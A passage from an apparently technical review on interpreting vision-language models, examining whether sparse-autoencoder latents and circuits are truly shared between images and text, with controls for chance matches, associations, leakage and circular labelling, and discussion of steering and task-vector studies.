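| Compare matched image and text latents | directions differ | directions differ only by what is specific to each modality | they differ, by 0.42 for baseball |
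| Reward agreement | reconstruction gets worse | reconstruction stays about the same | clearly worse for CLIP, unchanged for SigLIP2 |
| Remove unimodal latents | matching gets much worse | matching stays about the same | worse for CLIP, little change in the other five |
| Use a larger autoencoder with no reward | more splitting | shared latents remain | shared latents remain, but the number active also changed |

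The results suggest that the amount of sharing varies between models. In SigLIP2, the reward raised the ratio of bimodal to unimodal contributions from 0.71 to 1.48 without increasing reconstruction error, which is hard to explain if it was forcing very different directions together. In CLIP, reconstruction error rose by about 16 per cent, so the reward was probably forcing some very different directions together. Results from CLIP, the model researchers have studied most, may be unusually favourable to the view that images and text use separate features.

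When assessing a single latent, the type of autoencoder matters more than the total number of shared latents. A bridge latent is likely to reflect something in the model if it appears in several autoencoders of different types and sizes that were not trained to produce agreement. If it appears only when the reward for agreement is strong enough, it could be an average of two directions. The text-trained autoencoders discussed earlier have an advantage here because images did not influence which latents they learned.

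To help settle what the distance between the two baseball directions means, researchers could estimate the general "image" and "text" directions from thousands of unrelated inputs, remove them from the baseball directions, and measure the distance again. If it fell from 0.42 to nearly zero, CLIP would have one baseball direction plus a general marker for each modality. If it stayed near 0.42, the difference would be specific to baseball, and a single latent for both images and text would leave out part of how CLIP represents each.

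## What else can produce false agreement, and which controls expose it?

Even a latent that appears in several types of autoencoder can respond to a word and its picture for reasons that have little to do with the thing they both refer to. The response to the picture may be a coincidence. The latent may track something that usually accompanies the thing, or it may have several unrelated meanings. The model may have copied information from the picture into the text, or the labelling method may make two different responses look alike. Researchers need several controls, because a control that exposes a coincidence can miss an association.

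### Chance responses to a picture

A picture enters a LLaVA-type model as hundreds of patches, so a latent has hundreds of opportunities to respond to it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on one layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. It keeps the 256 strongest latents for each token, and the researchers examined 576 patches per picture. If all latents were equally likely to be active, the probability that a given latent was active on a given patch would be 256/131,072, or 1/512. If the patches were also independent, the probability that it was active somewhere in the picture would be

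$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{512}\right)^{576}\approx 0.68$$

A researcher who counted any active patch as a response would therefore find that about two thirds of all latents respond to any given picture. By the same calculation, a latent has only a 3.8 per cent chance of being active somewhere in a 20-token caption. But there are so many latents that about 3,400 would still respond to both a given picture and a given caption, whether or not the caption described the picture.

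Real activity is much less even. Neighbouring patches look alike and tend to activate the same latents. If 576 patches provided only as much variety as 50 independent ones, the probability would fall from 68 to 9 per cent. Some latents are also far more active than others. If half were never active, the rest would be active twice as often, and the probability for each of those would rise to about 90 per cent. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports very uneven activity in the image encoder DINOv2, where most latents at layer 24 were active either on a single class of object or on many dissimilar ones. Latents active on many dissimilar classes would seem to agree with almost any word.

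Since researchers can't calculate the chance rate reliably, they have to measure it. They can do this by shuffling the pairs, so that the latent for "bridge" is tested on a picture of a toaster and the latent for "toaster" on a picture of a dog. Suppose 74 per cent of latents are active somewhere in the matching picture, and 68 per cent are active somewhere in a shuffled one. If a share *s* of the latents truly respond to the matching picture and the others respond at the chance rate *q*, the observed rate is *o* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*, which gives

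$$s=\frac{o-q}{1-q}=\frac{0.74-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.19$$

The apparent agreement of 74 per cent would then reflect a real response in only about 19 per cent of the latents.

Zhang's team avoided part of this problem by averaging each latent's activity over all the patches, so one stray patch had little influence. They then took the five pictures with the highest averages out of about 46,700. But even a latent that responds at random will have a top five, so a ranking also needs a comparison with mismatched pairs.

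There seems to be no documented case of a published shared feature that turned out to be pure coincidence. But a study can find such a case only if it looks at mismatched pairs. For example, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports the overlap between a question about a clock and LLaVA's description of a clock, but not between that question and a description of a toaster. Some overlap is likely even in the mismatched pair, because both texts involve ordinary English prose about household objects.

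### Things that usually go together

Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The word "banana" in black letters contains no yellow, so the neuron must be responding to something the model has learned about bananas. It would probably also respond to photographs of ripe bananas, so a researcher who tested only bananas could easily label it a "banana" neuron. Testing it on images of a yellow raincoat or an unripe banana would reveal the mistake. Similarly, a "morning" neuron responds to pictures of breakfast, so it might be mistaken for a breakfast neuron.

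Shuffling the pairs would probably not expose these errors. It would match the word "banana" with pictures of buses, staplers and dogs, most of which aren't yellow, so the neuron's response to bananas would still stand out.

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, show how strongly such associations can affect CLIP's answers. They used RN50x4, the version of CLIP in which Goh's team studied individual neurons. They made 494 pictures, each showing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of the two from five options. CLIP was almost always right when shown a single object, but with two it did worse than guessing and chose the other object's colour about 80 per cent of the time. For example, it described a lemon next to an aubergine as purple.

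Yamada's team suggests that CLIP treats a picture as a collection of concepts without recording which colour belongs to which object. For a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, the caption "yellow lemon" covers only the lemon, while "purple lemon" covers both, because "purple" is so closely associated with aubergines that it can partly stand in for one.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine. With two such objects, CLIP lost its strong preference for the other object's colour and chose between their colours almost at random, as one would expect if the preference came from association. It still identified the colour of a single oddly coloured object 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that unusual pictures didn't confuse it in general. Without that extra test, a missing response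 to an unusual picture could mean either that the researcher had removed an association or that the model couldn't interpret the picture.

These experiments tested CLIP's answers, so they don't show which neurons carry the associations. The effect was strongest in models trained to match pictures with captions, weaker in those trained to write captions, and almost absent in OFA, which was trained only to predict the next token. Researchers who find agreement in a CLIP-type model therefore especially need to control for association.

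The control for a single feature is to vary the object and its usual setting separately. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of pictures that activate each of two latents, one that tracks surfboards and one that tracks waves.

| Picture | Surfboard latent | Wave latent |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard on a wave | 90% | 90% |
| Surfboard in a garage | 80% | 10% |
| Wave without a surfboard | 5% | 85% |
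| Garage without a surfboard | 5% | 5% |

The two latents are indistinguishable in the first row, which shows the kind of picture a search for "surfboard" is most likely to find. Across all four rows, adding a surfboard to a scene raises the surfboard latent's response rate by an average of 80 percentage points, but the wave latent's by only 5.

This control is weak because researchers have to guess which associations matter. They may think of waves but not of the watermark that a photo agency puts on its surfing pictures. Parts of an object are even harder to control for, because a car without wheels is both an unusual picture and arguably a less complete example of a car. Yamada's team found the same bias for parts and wholes, such as wheels and cars.

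### Unrelated meanings behind similar examples

Polysemantic features are another possible cause. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a feature could produce false agreement if it responded to a word because of one meaning and to the matching pictures because of another. Lee and colleagues show how an autoencoder with too few latents can combine directions in this way. However, there seems to be no documented case of unrelated meanings producing a false match between a word and its picture.

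Looking only at a feature's strongest examples can miss much of what it does, as happened with CLIP's East Africa neuron, whose strongest examples were flags and country names. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 inputs. Five hundred are about bridges and activate it strongly, while the other 9,500 are about ferries and activate it more weakly. The 20 strongest examples will all be about bridges, in both text and pictures, but a random sample of 20 active inputs will include only one about bridges on average.

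Researchers should therefore sample from the whole range of activations. If a second meaning accounts for a share *f* of the active inputs, a random sample of *n* will miss it completely with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a meaning accounts for 10 per cent of a latent's activating examples, a random sample of 20 has a 12 per cent chance of missing it entirely, and a sample of 50 has a 0.5 per cent chance. Looking at more of the strongest examples may not reveal a second meaning, because it may never appear among them. It is sensible to divide the range of activation strengths into bands and sample from each, separately for text and images. If the strong examples in both concern bridges, but the weak text examples concern ferries and the weak pictures show dogs, the text and images agree only at high strengths.

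### Do neurons mix meanings less than researchers thought?

Several articles from late 2026 argue that unrelated mixtures are much rarer than most researchers believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that the mixtures in InceptionV1 came from flaws in its architecture and in the tools used to study it. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to its architecture, at least 99 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

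If this is right, researchers should worry less about a neuron that responds to both bridges and tax law. But the estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. One could reasonably count these as part of the same job, but a picture of a steam engine would still be a false match for the word "Titanic".

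Cammarata's explanation of how neurons acquire these offshoots makes association seem more important. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through a chain of spelling and meaning. A neuron could come to respond to both a word and a picture through a similar chain.

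In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a language model's output, rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is active on two unrelated subjects even though its output has a single meaning. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

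By this standard, a neuron that promoted the word "crane" for both birds and machines would also have a single meaning. Yet it would produce false agreement in a test of whether it represents a bird. The 1 per cent finding therefore doesn't reduce the need to check what activates a feature.

It is also unclear how much weak activations matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. If most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, it is reasonable to examine those first. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this result comes from one model, and repeats the test on 23 other or related models. For the same increase in error, the Gemma 3 models had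 to keep between 21.5 per cent (the largest model) and 37.9 per cent (the smallest) of their neurons on each token, compared with about 7.8 per cent for Qwen. Medium-strength activations may therefore be too important to ignore in Gemma.

Tigges and colleagues also had a model predict from a neuron's written description whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "bridges" could still score well for a neuron that tracked transport in general, because most random passages concern neither. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

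These studies suggest that neurons in language models are less likely to respond to a mixture of unrelated things than many researchers assumed. They provide little evidence about the latents of an autoencoder, which can merge directions even if the model keeps them separate. The main results also come from text, so they don't show whether a neuron with one role in text has the same role for pictures.

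### Text that follows a picture

In a language model, each token can take in information from the tokens before it. LLaVA-type models usually receive the picture before the text, so the activations at a word can contain information about the picture. A latent's responses to the word and the picture in the same run are therefore not independent measurements.

Lanza and colleagues recorded latents in this way, running each picture through LLaVA-NeXT-8B with a question and answer about it and averaging each latent's activity separately over the patches and the text tokens. They used an autoencoder at layer 24. In a related model built on a different language model, *Line of Sight* found that the text tokens had received most of the information they needed from the picture by about layer 12. If LLaVA-NeXT-8B works similarly, the text tokens could easily have received the picture's content by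 layer 24.

One latent that Lanza's team classed as multimodal concerns breakfast food. In the text, it was active on words such as "eggs" and "bacon", but also on "and", "of" and "over". It could have been active on these small words because of the food words around them or because of the picture. Both were present, so we can't tell from the recording which was responsible.

The control is to present each input alone, recording the latent's response to the picture without any text about its subject and to the text without a picture. A researcher could also pair the text about eggs and bacon with an unrelated picture, such as one of a car park. If the latent stays active on the text in both cases, it responds to text about breakfast. If its activity on the text disappears without the breakfast picture, the earlier response came from the picture. The study doesn't include this comparison,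 so nobody knows how many of its 132 multimodal latents would pass. Although the route by which information leaks is well documented, false shared latents caused by it are not.

Putting the text first doesn't solve the problem, because the patches could then take in information from the words, even from an instruction such as "Look at this breakfast". The model's answer can also carry information from the picture into the text, as in the clock test above. Writing inside the picture can also produce false agreement, so researchers should exclude pictures with labels or captions.

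### When similar models write and check the labels

Researchers often write separate descriptions of the pictures and the text that activate a latent, then compare the two. This works only if the descriptions are accurate and independent, but the models that write them are often related to the models that check them.

For each latent, Zhang and colleagues took the five pictures that activated it most, blacked out everything except the most active patches, and had a larger LLaVA model describe what the pictures had in common. They then used CLIP to score how well the description fitted the pictures. The average score was 23.6, compared with 18.2 for random pictures, so the descriptions contain some information about the pictures.

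This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the same five pictures were used both to write the description and to test it. If five random photographs all happened to include people outdoors, a description saying so would fit them better than five other random photographs, even though no latent had selected them. Second, CLIP is not an independent check, because LLaVA-NeXT receives its pictures through a version of CLIP. If CLIP mistakes a dog with the word "pizza" written on it for a pizza, a pizza latent may activate in LLaVA-NeXT, and CLIP may then rate "pizza" as a good description.

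GPT-4o judged 89 per cent of the descriptions in its sample to be consistent with the active parts of the pictures, while people accepted 75 per cent of the 60 they checked. With so few descriptions, the margin of error on the human figure is about 11 percentage points either way, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Both judges also saw the pictures that the descriptions came from, so their verdicts don't show whether a description would predict the latent's response to new pictures.

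Lanza's team made the two sets of labels less independent by giving their model the related questions and answers when it described a latent's pictures, and the pictures when it described the text. Suppose a latent responds to water in pictures and to verbs such as "paddle" in text. A model given both could label each set "kayaking", although the latent responds to different things. The team told the model to concentrate on whichever it was describing, but it may still have used the other.

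The additional information seemed to improve the picture labels considerably. Lanza's team used CLIP to compare the pictures for each latent with all the labels, and the correct label came first 45 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent with Zhang's method. But these were again the pictures from which the model had written the label. When the team instead scored the pictures against broad categories such as "scene" and "texture", the average CLIP score rose only from 20.8 to 22.0, and the score from ALIGN, a similar model, hardly changed. The categories may be too broad to detect an improvement, so the second test doesn't show that the first was misleading, but the evidence for the improvement still comes mainly from a circular test.

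Lanza and colleagues had a better check for the text labels. They gave the labels to a language model that couldn't see the pictures and had it judge whether each one applied to randomly sampled sentences. *Line of Sight* uses another useful control. People rated some of the same outputs as its automated judge, and the two agreed closely.

Labels that exist before anyone examines the latents avoid circularity altogether. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and their place in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that people compiled. For each latent, the researchers found the smallest WordNet group containing every class that activated it, then measured coverage:

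$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{classes that activate the latent}}{\text{all ImageNet classes in that group}}$$

A latent that is active on both of ImageNet's whales, the killer whale and the grey whale, and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on toasters, the smallest group containing everything it responds to must include animals and appliances, so this one stray response brings its coverage close to zero. Across the layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. This is a small proportion of the latents, but no model had to name them or judge whether the names fitted.

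### A worked design for a "crane" feature

The word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so it is useful for testing whether a latent tracks a thing or its name. Suppose an autoencoder trained on text from a LLaVA-type model has a latent that seems to represent the bird.

Researchers first write passages that use "crane" in each sense, the bird and the machine. The context that shows which meaning is intended has to come before the word, as in "The ornithologist watched the flock land and photographed a crane". "The crane stood beside the river" is worse because nothing before "crane" shows the meaning. They also write passages that describe the bird without naming it, for example as a tall grey wader with a red crown.

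The pictures show both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, as well as herons, which look like the bird and live in similar places. Some show a crane on a plain background and others show a marsh without birds, to test whether the latent responds to the crane or to its usual surroundings. People can check the labels, or the researchers can use ImageNet, which has separate classes for the bird and the machine. No photograph should contain writing. Separate images show the word "crane" or a nonsense word such as "crade", to test whether the latent responds to the written name or to any letters.

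The researchers present every input alone and set the threshold for a response in advance. For example, they could average the latent's activity over all the patches and choose a level that only 5 per cent of unrelated pictures exceed. The chance of an accidental response is then 5 per cent per picture instead of 68 per cent. With 50 photographs of the bird, they would expect two or three accidental responses. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 6,300 attempts.

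Even so, if the researchers tested all 131,072 latents, about 21 would pass by chance. They should therefore choose a few candidates using text and test only those on pictures. They should also set aside some passages and pictures until they have settled on a label.

The table shows what to expect if the latent represents the bird, detects the word, or responds to wetlands and the things found there.

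| Input | Bird concept | Word detector | Association with wetlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crane" in a passage about marsh birds | yes | yes | yes |
| "Crane" in a passage about construction | no | yes | no |
| Description of the bird in a marsh, without its name | yes | no | yes |
| Photograph of the bird in a marsh | yes | no* | yes |
| Photograph of the bird on a plain background | yes | no* | weak or none |
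| Photograph of a marsh without birds | no | no | yes |
| Photograph of a heron in a marsh | weak or none | no | yes |
| Photograph of a construction crane | no | no* | no |
| Image of the word "crane" | possibly | if the model can read it | possibly |
| Image of the word "crade" | no | no | no |

The entries marked with an asterisk could be "yes" in a model where pictures activate word detectors, as pictures of clouds seem to have done with the "cloud computing" latent. In such a model, a detector for the word "crane" should respond to photographs of both the bird and the machine. Including photographs of construction cranes therefore reveals a word detector that we would mistake for a concept in the usual test, which uses pictures of only one kind of thing.

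Testing the latent on a crane against a plain background and on an empty marsh separates the concept of a crane from its association with marshes. Comparing only the word in its usual context with a photograph of a crane in a marsh would not, because either explanation predicts a response to both. If the latent responds as strongly to herons as to cranes, even on a plain background, but not to an empty marsh, it probably represents the concept of wading birds, and "crane" would be the wrong name for it.

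The researchers also sample passages and pictures from each band of the latent's activation range, because a latent might pass every test in the table and still respond at medium strength to something the table omits, such as umbrellas.

The last control is to repeat the whole procedure, including training a new autoencoder, on a copy of the language model with random weights. Latents in this copy can still get convincing labels from text. If the researchers keep the trained image encoder, its outputs for different photographs of cranes will also be similar. But nothing links the photographs to the word, so a latent should pass both tests only by chance or because of a flaw in the procedure. If the random copy has about as many passing latents as the trained model, the researchers can't treat a pass as evidence of a concept.

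## Does the model use a shared feature in the same way for words and pictures?

The tests in the crane experiment only record when a latent is active, so a latent could pass all of them and still affect the model's answers only when the input is the word. To find out how the model uses the latent, researchers have to change it and see how the answer changes, once with the bird's name as input and once with its photograph. The main published experiments either make only part of this comparison or make it for something larger than a single latent.

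### Steering, ablation and swapping

Suppose a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has a strength of 2 on both the bridge's name and its photograph, and someone asks which city the bridge is in. When the input is the name, the model copies the latent's value to the last token, where it produces the answer. When the input is the photograph, the model doesn't use the latent and instead copies an equally strong value from a separate visual direction. The score for "San Francisco" is the sum of the values that reach the last token.

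| Measurement | Name | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Latent's strength | 2 | 2 |
| Score for "San Francisco" | 2 | 2 |
| Score after removing the latent | 0 | 2 |
| Score after adding 3 to the latent at the last token | 5 | 5 |

The latent responds equally to both inputs, and steering it at the last token has the same effect on both. Only ablation shows that the model doesn't use it for photographs. But ablation can miss a feature's role if other features carry the same information, and removing a direction that many computations need can damage the model in general.

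In a swap test, a researcher could copy the activations from a sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge into a run where the model processes a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model then answers "Sydney" when asked where the bridge is, its later layers can use information from text in place of information from a picture. But an activation vector contains many features, so a successful swap doesn't show which feature caused the answer.

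Steering is the easiest of these tests to pass for the wrong reason. If one ignores rescaling, adding a direction **d** with strength α to the last token's final activation changes the score of a word *w* by

$$\Delta s_w=\alpha\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u}_w$$

where **u** is the vector the model uses to score that word. Nothing in this formula depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5 and α is 4, the score rises by 2, and the word becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. This happens whether the model has just processed a sentence, a photograph or a blank image. A direction that only promotes the word "bridge" would therefore seem to work for both text and pictures.

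### Changing what the model reports about a picture

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single image latent can change which words a model writes. They trained an autoencoder on patches from the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, then fixed one latent at a chosen value on every patch. When they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a love poem, it wrote more about pencils as they raised the value of a pencil latent. When they set latents for knives and laptops to negative values, LLaVA first misidentified the objects as wooden utensils and a computer monitor, then left them out of its descriptions.

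To measure the effect of steering, the researchers had LLaVA describe an image in one word and used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 pictures that most activated the latent. On the white image, steering 1,000 latents one at a time raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. ImageNet pictures scored 0.283 with the correct class name and 0.185 with a random one. Pach and colleagues report a 22 per cent improvement, which is the increase relative to the starting score. The increase is about half the gap between the scores for random and correct names.

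LLaVA can evidently turn one image latent into a suitable word. However, the autoencoder learned from images alone, and the encoder that contains the latent never receives text tokens, so we cannot test whether the latent plays the same role when the model processes text.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, started from text instead. They took three vision-language models and the text-only language models from which developers had built them. For each of four concepts, including spatial relations and counting, they wrote about 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "under" in "She put the book under the chair". Their most effective method, mean shift, subtracts the average activation on the other words from the average on the marked words:

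$$\mathbf{m}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{marked}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{other}}$$

They added a multiple of this vector to the vision-language model's activations in one layer while it answered questions about pictures. They used separate questions to choose the layer and the multiple, and never added the vector at the token that produces the answer. As a baseline, they tried 30 written instructions, such as one to emphasise objects' relative positions, and kept the best. The table gives accuracy on 150 questions about spatial relations.

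| Model | No steering | Best instruction | Vector added to text tokens | Vector added to image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |

The largest gain here is 11 more correct answers out of 150, so these results alone would be weak evidence. But with the same layers and strengths, mean shift also raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on five other sets of questions, compared with 1.0 for instructions. Gan and colleagues tested two of these sets for statistical significance, and mean shift significantly improved accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and question set. Accuracy fell very slightly in the sixth. One of the two sets required the model to answer with the letter of the correct caption, so a vector that merely promoted words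 like "left" wouldn't have helped there.

A vector derived from text can therefore improve answers about pictures, but that doesn't mean the model uses it in the same way for words and pictures. For spatial relations, the vector worked better when applied to the text tokens, which contain the question, than to the image tokens. In Idefics3, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so steering a question that follows the picture can't change how the model processes the picture. The vector may only help the model interpret the question.

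The steering vector's effect may also be less specific than its name suggests. In PaliGemma2-3B, a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations, and the study did not test random vectors of the same length for comparison. The largest gain, from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent, came when Idefics3 counted objects in simple computer-generated scenes. Without steering, the model had done better on a supposedly harder version of this test, so the vector may have corrected a problem in how it answered rather than improved its visual ability.

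A small experiment with colours gives better evidence about image tokens. Gan and colleagues took a "red" latent from an autoencoder for the text-only model and added its direction to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens for a plain yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then to red. Similarly, steering a red picture towards blue changed the answer to purple and then to blue. The model seems to have combined the added direction with the colour in the picture. But "orange" may also lie between "yellow" and "red" in the model's representation of words, in which case a push towards the word "red" could produce the same sequence.

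### Moving a task from text to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, swapped activations between text and image runs. They gave a model five written examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and saved its activation at the colon just before an answer. This activation is called a task vector because it summarises the task shown in the examples. They then showed the model a picture, such as a flag, with no instructions, and inserted the task vector at the corresponding position. If the model could use the vector, it would name the capital of the flag's country.

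They tested six tasks on three models. LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from several example images, so two of its entries are missing.

| Information about the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Guessing the commonest answer in the examples | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Written examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
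| Task vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| Task vector from written examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

The vector from written examples worked better than the examples themselves, which often led the model to describe the picture instead of doing the task. The vector also worked better than examples that used pictures. Task vectors from the original text-only language models worked about as well, with average accuracies of 37 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and 52 per cent in Idefics2. The operation therefore probably existed before the models learned to process images.

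The averages include some weak cases. Only a few flavours are common, so a vector that promotes "sweet" will often be right, and LLaVA-1.5's 31 per cent on that task is no better than guessing. The results for capitals are more convincing, because a vector that promoted one particular word could not produce a different correct capital for each flag. Guessing was right 0 per cent of the time, while the vector from written examples reached 61 per cent in Idefics2.

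Text and image vectors were still not interchangeable. In Idefics2, vectors from written examples gave 65 per cent accuracy on written questions and 51 per cent on pictures, while those from image examples gave 42 and 31 per cent. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are noisier because the model has to recognise each picture before working out the task.

This is good evidence of a common role for an operation such as "name the capital", but not for a thing such as a bridge. The task vector also comes from a text token, even when the examples are pictures. In a middle layer of Idefics2, the task vectors grouped by task, while the tokens for the example words and pictures stayed separated by modality. The model seems to bring the two modalities together when it summarises the examples.

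### Different components for matching tasks

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether a model uses the same parts to solve a problem in text and in pictures. They wrote five pairs of matching tasks and tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on them. In one pair, the model counts the trees in a written list or in an image. In another, it names the country of a landmark from the landmark's name or photograph.

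For each task, they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of attention heads and neurons that can do most of the work. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, kept the most important ones, and replaced the activity of the rest with activity from a prompt with a different answer. A circuit was large enough if it preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then compared the text circuit A with the image circuit B using

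$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and corrected the result for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. The average was 18 per cent, but it varied a great deal by position.

| Position | Overlap | Effect of exchanging components |
|---|---|---|
| Image, or the text that replaces it | about 0% | no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | little loss |
| Last token | 38% | little loss |

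These percentages can make the circuits seem less similar than they are, because they count shared components as a fraction of all the distinct components in the two circuits. If two circuits each have 100 components and share 55, they have 145 distinct components in total, so their overlap is 38 per cent. For circuits of that size, an overlap of 12 per cent means that they share about 21 components. If one circuit is twice as large as the other, their overlap can't exceed 50 per cent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

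For the results in the table's last column, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged lists of components rather than activations. For example, they ran the text task with the components that the image circuit uses to process the question. The circuit still worked, so the model has different components that can do much the same job. The exchange failed for the components that process the image or its written equivalent.

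Low overlap between the text and image circuits doesn't rule out a shared latent. One neuron can add a direction to the residual stream when the model reads "Golden Gate Bridge", and a different neuron can add the same direction when the model processes a photograph of the bridge. A latent further on would respond to both, and later layers could use it in the same way, even if the two circuits shared no neurons up to that point. The failed exchange is stronger evidence against a common role, but only in how the model processes the image's own tokens.

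Image tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, which Nikankin and colleagues thought might be too late to help. They tested this by copying image activations from later layers back into earlier ones and running the model again. This raised accuracy on image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap with text tasks. The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they report the best of many combinations of layers. But doing the same with text usually helped less, so extra processing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

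The intervention helped least with facts about people and landmarks, the task most like recognising the Golden Gate Bridge. Accuracy there rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Making the image tokens resemble text earlier was evidently not enough for the model to retrieve the facts it associates with a name when given a picture.

### Concepts missing from the image-text pairs

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that image models and language models organise concepts too differently for a simple connection to align them. They are responding to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations whatever their data. If **v**ᵢ is an image model's vector for a concept and **w**ᵢ is a language model's vector for the same concept,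 a linear map can turn every **v**ᵢ into the matching **w**ᵢ only if, for all numbers *a*ᵢ,

$$\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i\mathbf{w}_i=0$$

For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image model, the same must be true in the language model.

One test used 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten of 746 concepts more than 75 per cent of the time, but image models did so less than 45 per cent of the time. Some of this difference comes from words that are hard to depict, since the concepts include "smartest" and "unreasonable". Another test compared the similarity of two pictures in an image model with the similarity of their captions in a text model. By this measure, image and text models differed about three times as much as two text models did. But two image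 models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, differed almost eleven times as much, so the measure also reflects differences other than modality.

Their experiment with missing concepts is more convincing. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an image encoder trained to classify pictures without using captions. Before training the connection to the language model, they removed image-text pairs that mentioned or appeared to show certain objects, such as zebras and umbrellas. The image encoder could recognise these objects and the language model could describe them, but the connection had not learned to link the two.

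| System | Objects named after training without them | Objects named after training on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The LLaVA models trained without these pairs described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe and an umbrella as a colourful kite. Learning what a zebra looks like and what the word means was usually not enough for a model to connect the two. Whether a model uses the same feature for a zebra's name and its picture may therefore depend on whether its training included pictures of zebras with suitable text.

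A little data may be enough to create the missing connection. When the researchers accidentally left in about 20 pairs that spelled "toothbrush" as two words, the larger model recognised toothbrushes much more often. Similar leaks may also have raised the 21.5 per cent figure. The experiment therefore shows that the connection doesn't generalise well to new concepts, but it doesn't show that the models fail to share concepts after ordinary training.

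Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoders were more similar to the language model tended to do better on four tests of common visual failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of reasoning, so the better visual results don't seem to come from those encoders being better in general. But 26 of the encoders were modified versions of standard ones, so the 37 results aren't fully independent, and the researchers call most of their evidence circumstantial. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they don't establish the researchers' claim that greater scale won't remove the misalignment.

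### Do the results conflict?

The studies mostly agree when we compare results from the same stage of processing. Luo and colleagues found a common role at a text token, after the model had summarised its examples, and Nikankin and colleagues found interchangeable components at the question and the last token. The strongest evidence of separate processing concerns the image tokens and the connection between the image encoder and the language model.

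If this explanation is right, vectors from text should work less well on image tokens than on text tokens. They did for spatial relations in all three models that Gan and colleagues steered. For counting, mean shift worked better on image tokens, but only by one to three questions out of 150.

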